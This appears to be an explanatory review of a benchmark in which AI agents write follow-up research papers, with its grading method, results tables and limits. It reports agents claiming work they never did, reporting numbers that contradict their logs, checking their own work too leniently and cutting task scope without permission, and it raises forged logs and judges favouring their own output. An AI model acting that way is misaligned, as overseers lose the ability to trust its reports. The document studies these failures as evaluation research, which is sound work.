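The scientists also set the conditions that a follow-up had to meet. Claude Opus 5 turned these into detailed instructions and rubrics. This risks anchoring the scientists to a model's draft, but they then made 112 edits. For example, one condition vaguely required an improvement on the "vast majority" of five test functions. The scientists changed it so that the best outcome required a large improvement on at least four. The agents saw all the conditions in advance.

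Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, and had to submit a follow-up paper with its own code and logs. It had internet access, no time limit and, for six of the tasks, eight powerful graphics processors. When an agent stopped, the evaluators could relaunch it to review and improve its work, for up to five rounds. Nine agents produced 135 submissions in a total of 1,943 hours.

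The evaluators applied three separate tests:

- Integrity: the paper describes work that the agent really did, and its claims match the code and logs.
- Completeness: the submission contains everything needed to grade it.
- Sufficiency: the results meet the scientist's conditions for success.

GPT-6 Astra graded each submission four times, and a condition counted as met only if it passed in at least three of the four gradings. A submission was valid only if it met every condition in all three tests. None of the 135 submissions was valid, and 114 failed on integrity.

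The last three columns of the table below show how many of each agent's 15 submissions passed each test. The figures in brackets show how many passed a lenient version, which requires meeting only 90 per cent of the test's conditions.

| Agent | Integrity conditions met (%) | Other conditions met (%) | Integrity | Completeness | Sufficiency |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8 | 83.6 | 11 (13) | 1 (8) | 0 (4) |
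| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4 | 80.0 | 4 (9) | 0 (4) | 0 (3) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7 | 74.9 | 6 (9) | 0 (1) | 0 (3) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5 | 71.0 | 0 (0) | 0 (1) | 0 (2) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3 | 60.2 | 0 (0) | 0 (1) | 0 (0) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7 | 51.8 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5 | 66.8 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4 | 52.9 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4 | 44.3 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |

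One submission by GPT-6 Astra passed both integrity and completeness, but it didn't meet the scientist's conditions for success.

### What the agents did wrong

Of the 114 submissions that failed on integrity, many failed in more than one way. In 90, the paper didn't match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had never done. Lee and colleagues describe all 114 as "not honest", which is too strong. The integrity test doesn't separate deception from mistakes, such as changing the code and forgetting to update the paper, although readers can't trust the paper in either case.

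The team also read the logs of 64 submissions to see how the failures arose. In 58, the agent had checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four versions of a quantum algorithm at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then based its final check on the schedule instead of the plan, so the check showed that all 41 runs had finished even though four planned runs had never started.

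In 21 of the 64, the agent reduced the scope of the task without permission. One task required 64 image filters, but GLM-5.3 used 16 to save computing time, even though it had no deadline. Human researchers cut corners too. In Si and colleagues' study, one replaced a planned human evaluation with a model judge.

In the remaining pattern, which appeared in 34 submissions, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement but wrote up the shortfall instead of fixing it. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol developed a method that beat the baseline on one split of the data but lost to it on the full dataset, and did worse on three further materials. It tried to improve the method, then reported these results and finished. Lee and colleagues count this as a failure to go back and try another approach, but this pattern is harder to judge than the others because reporting the shortfall is good science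 if the method can't be made to work.

Some tasks accept a negative finding. Others require agents to beat an existing method, and nobody has yet shown that this is possible. There is also no human baseline. A score of zero on sufficiency therefore doesn't show how far the agents are behind the scientists who set the tasks.

### How much depends on the strict rule

The all-or-nothing rule explains part of the result. GPT-6 Astra met 83.6 per cent of the conditions for completeness and sufficiency. If a rubric had 20 such conditions and failures were independent, the agent would meet all of them only 2.8 per cent of the time (0.836²⁰ = 0.028). It could do most of the work correctly and would still probably produce no valid submissions in 15 attempts.

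The lenient version better shows how close the agents came, with 12 of the 135 submissions from the nine agents meeting at least 90 per cent of the sufficiency conditions. Four of these were GPT-6 Astra's, so at most four of its 15 submissions could have passed all three tests even at the lower standard.

Many of the failures also involved records, with required files missing or inadequate in 128 submissions. These files included training logs for each repetition of an experiment and a dated plan written before the final tests. The plan matters because it stops an agent from choosing its analysis after seeing the results. But an incomplete log is a different kind of failure from a wrong conclusion, and only 83 submissions missed the scientific targets.

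A strict rule is easiest to defend for integrity, since one invented result is enough to make a paper untrustworthy, but it still magnifies the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly fails 2 per cent of the conditions that a submission meets, about 45 per cent of sound submissions will fail when there are 30 conditions (1 − 0.98³⁰ = 0.45). Grading four times reduces random errors but not consistent ones. In *Beyond fabrication*, Claude Opus 5.5 agreed only moderately with people about whether a paper's numbers could be traced to its results. Still, six of the agents in *Into the Unknown* met only 54 to 67 per cent of the integrity conditions, which is too low for occasional grading errors to explain.

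There are only 15 tasks, so an agent with a true success rate of 18 per cent would fail all of them about one time in 20 (0.82¹⁵ = 0.05). The tasks also cover only research that an agent can do on a computer, mostly in physics, chemistry and related fields.

Another concern is that GPT-6 Astra both graded the submissions and came first. Favouritism can't explain why it had no valid submissions, but it might explain some of its lead, because Pombal and colleagues found that judges can wrongly pass their own work. Lee and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each judge 52 submissions four times. GPT-6 Astra gave the same integrity verdict every time for 86.5 per cent of them, and Opus 5.5 did so for 69.2 per cent. That is a good reason to prefer GPT-6 Astra for reliability, but a biased judge can also be consistent. A full ranking from a model that hadn't entered would be more convincing.

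### Comparing the grader with the scientists

To check the grading, the scientists read three anonymous follow-ups to their own papers, written by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They judged whether each one met the direction they had set, listed the weaknesses they would raise as reviewers, and compared its quality and impact with the original. The team split the scientists' answers into separate criticisms, then checked whether the rubrics covered each one and, if so, whether the automatic grader had reached the same verdict. The percentages are averages over papers.

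| Question to the scientist | Criticisms | Covered by the rubrics (%) | Same verdict, where covered (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Does it meet the direction? | 41 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| What are its major weaknesses? | 133 | 97.0 | 80.3 |
| Does it match the original's quality and impact? | 73 | 89.1 | 68.7 |

The rubrics therefore covered about 97 per cent of the major weaknesses, even though the scientists approved the criteria before seeing any AI-written paper. The grader did less well. When every criticism counts equally, the rubrics covered 94.0 per cent of the weaknesses and the grader agreed on 83.2 per cent of those, so it caught about 78 per cent (0.940 × 0.832 = 0.78). For quality and impact, the same calculation gives only 48 per cent.

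One scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work motivated the new method. Two criteria covered this point, and the grader passed the paper on both because the paper compared its method with several others, though those comparisons didn't supply the missing explanation. Lee and colleagues conclude that the rubrics can check necessary conditions but that expert reviewers should still judge scientific merit.

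The comparison starts from faults that the scientists found, so it shows how often the grader misses a fault, but not how often the grader reports one that isn't there. False reports matter most for the 114 integrity failures, and none of the three questions asked about integrity directly. The scientists also saw no papers by GPT-6 Astra, so their answers can't show whether it favoured its own papers.

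### A hybrid based on records

Grading experiments this way is also a hybrid evaluation. The integrity test compares a paper's claims with fixed material, as DeepResearch Arena's factual score does, but uses code and logs instead of web pages. The sufficiency test then grades quality with a rubric.

In both DeepResearch Arena and *Into the Unknown*, the agent supplies the material that the evaluator checks it against. Deleting an awkward citation can raise a score in DeepResearch Arena, but deleting an awkward log in *Into the Unknown* risks a failure on completeness because the task specifies which records the agent must submit. A forged log would be harder to catch by reading alone than a missing one. PaperBench and PaperBenchX protect against this better because their evaluators rerun the code and produce the logs themselves.

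A submission must pass every test, so an interesting idea can't make up for an invented result, as it could if the scores were averaged. For the heat-pump analysis, an evaluator could rerun the code on the 500 homes to check the 60 per cent figure. An expert could then judge whether the analysis compared the right homes and corrected for the weather.

Grading like this is practical when the research is done on a computer. The 135 submissions took 63 hours to grade, or about 28 minutes each. But a rerun can't verify measurements from a laboratory or a field trial, and an agent that can only search and write has no experiment to submit.

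### Results that anyone can check

Agents fail these tests despite AI's research successes in 2026. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a move from formal proofs of olympiad problems in 2025 to research-level proofs in number theory and fluid dynamics a year later. A program can check every step of a formal proof, as with Fermat's Last Theorem. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement has the intended meaning, but nobody has to trust the agent's account of how it found the proof.

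Results in cryptography can also be checked directly. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures meant to resist quantum computers. Claude Mythos Preview found the attack while working with one researcher. The attack effectively halves the strength of a key. If breaking a key was supposed to take 2¹²⁸ steps, it would now take 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion times fewer. Other cryptographers could work through the attack, and HAWK's designers had good reason to look for a mistake.

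These successes are compatible with the failures in *Into the Unknown*, partly because a proof checker detects failed attempts. The agent can make a thousand bad attempts before one works, and the proof is still valid. An agent studying how much noise an algorithm can tolerate has to judge for itself whether its evidence is good enough, and lenient self-checking was the most common fault in the logs.

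The two kinds of evidence also count attempts differently. *Into the Unknown* reports every submission, while a laboratory announces the problems its models solved. An agent that solves one open problem in 20 would fail most tests of reliability, but it would produce about ten new results if it tried 200 problems. The agents in *Into the Unknown* also worked alone and didn't include Claude Mythos Preview, whereas a researcher worked with Claude on HAWK.

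Most empirical questions have no equivalent of a proof checker, but an evaluator can sometimes get closer to one by holding back data. In the heat-pump study, the evaluator could give the agent readings from 400 of the 500 homes and ask it to predict the shortfall in savings in the other 100. A program could score the predictions without relying on the agent's report. Accurate predictions wouldn't prove that newly heated rooms cause the shortfall, since the homes with those rooms might also be the worst insulated. The agent would still need to design a test that separates the two explanations, and someone who understands heating would have to judge whether the test does that.
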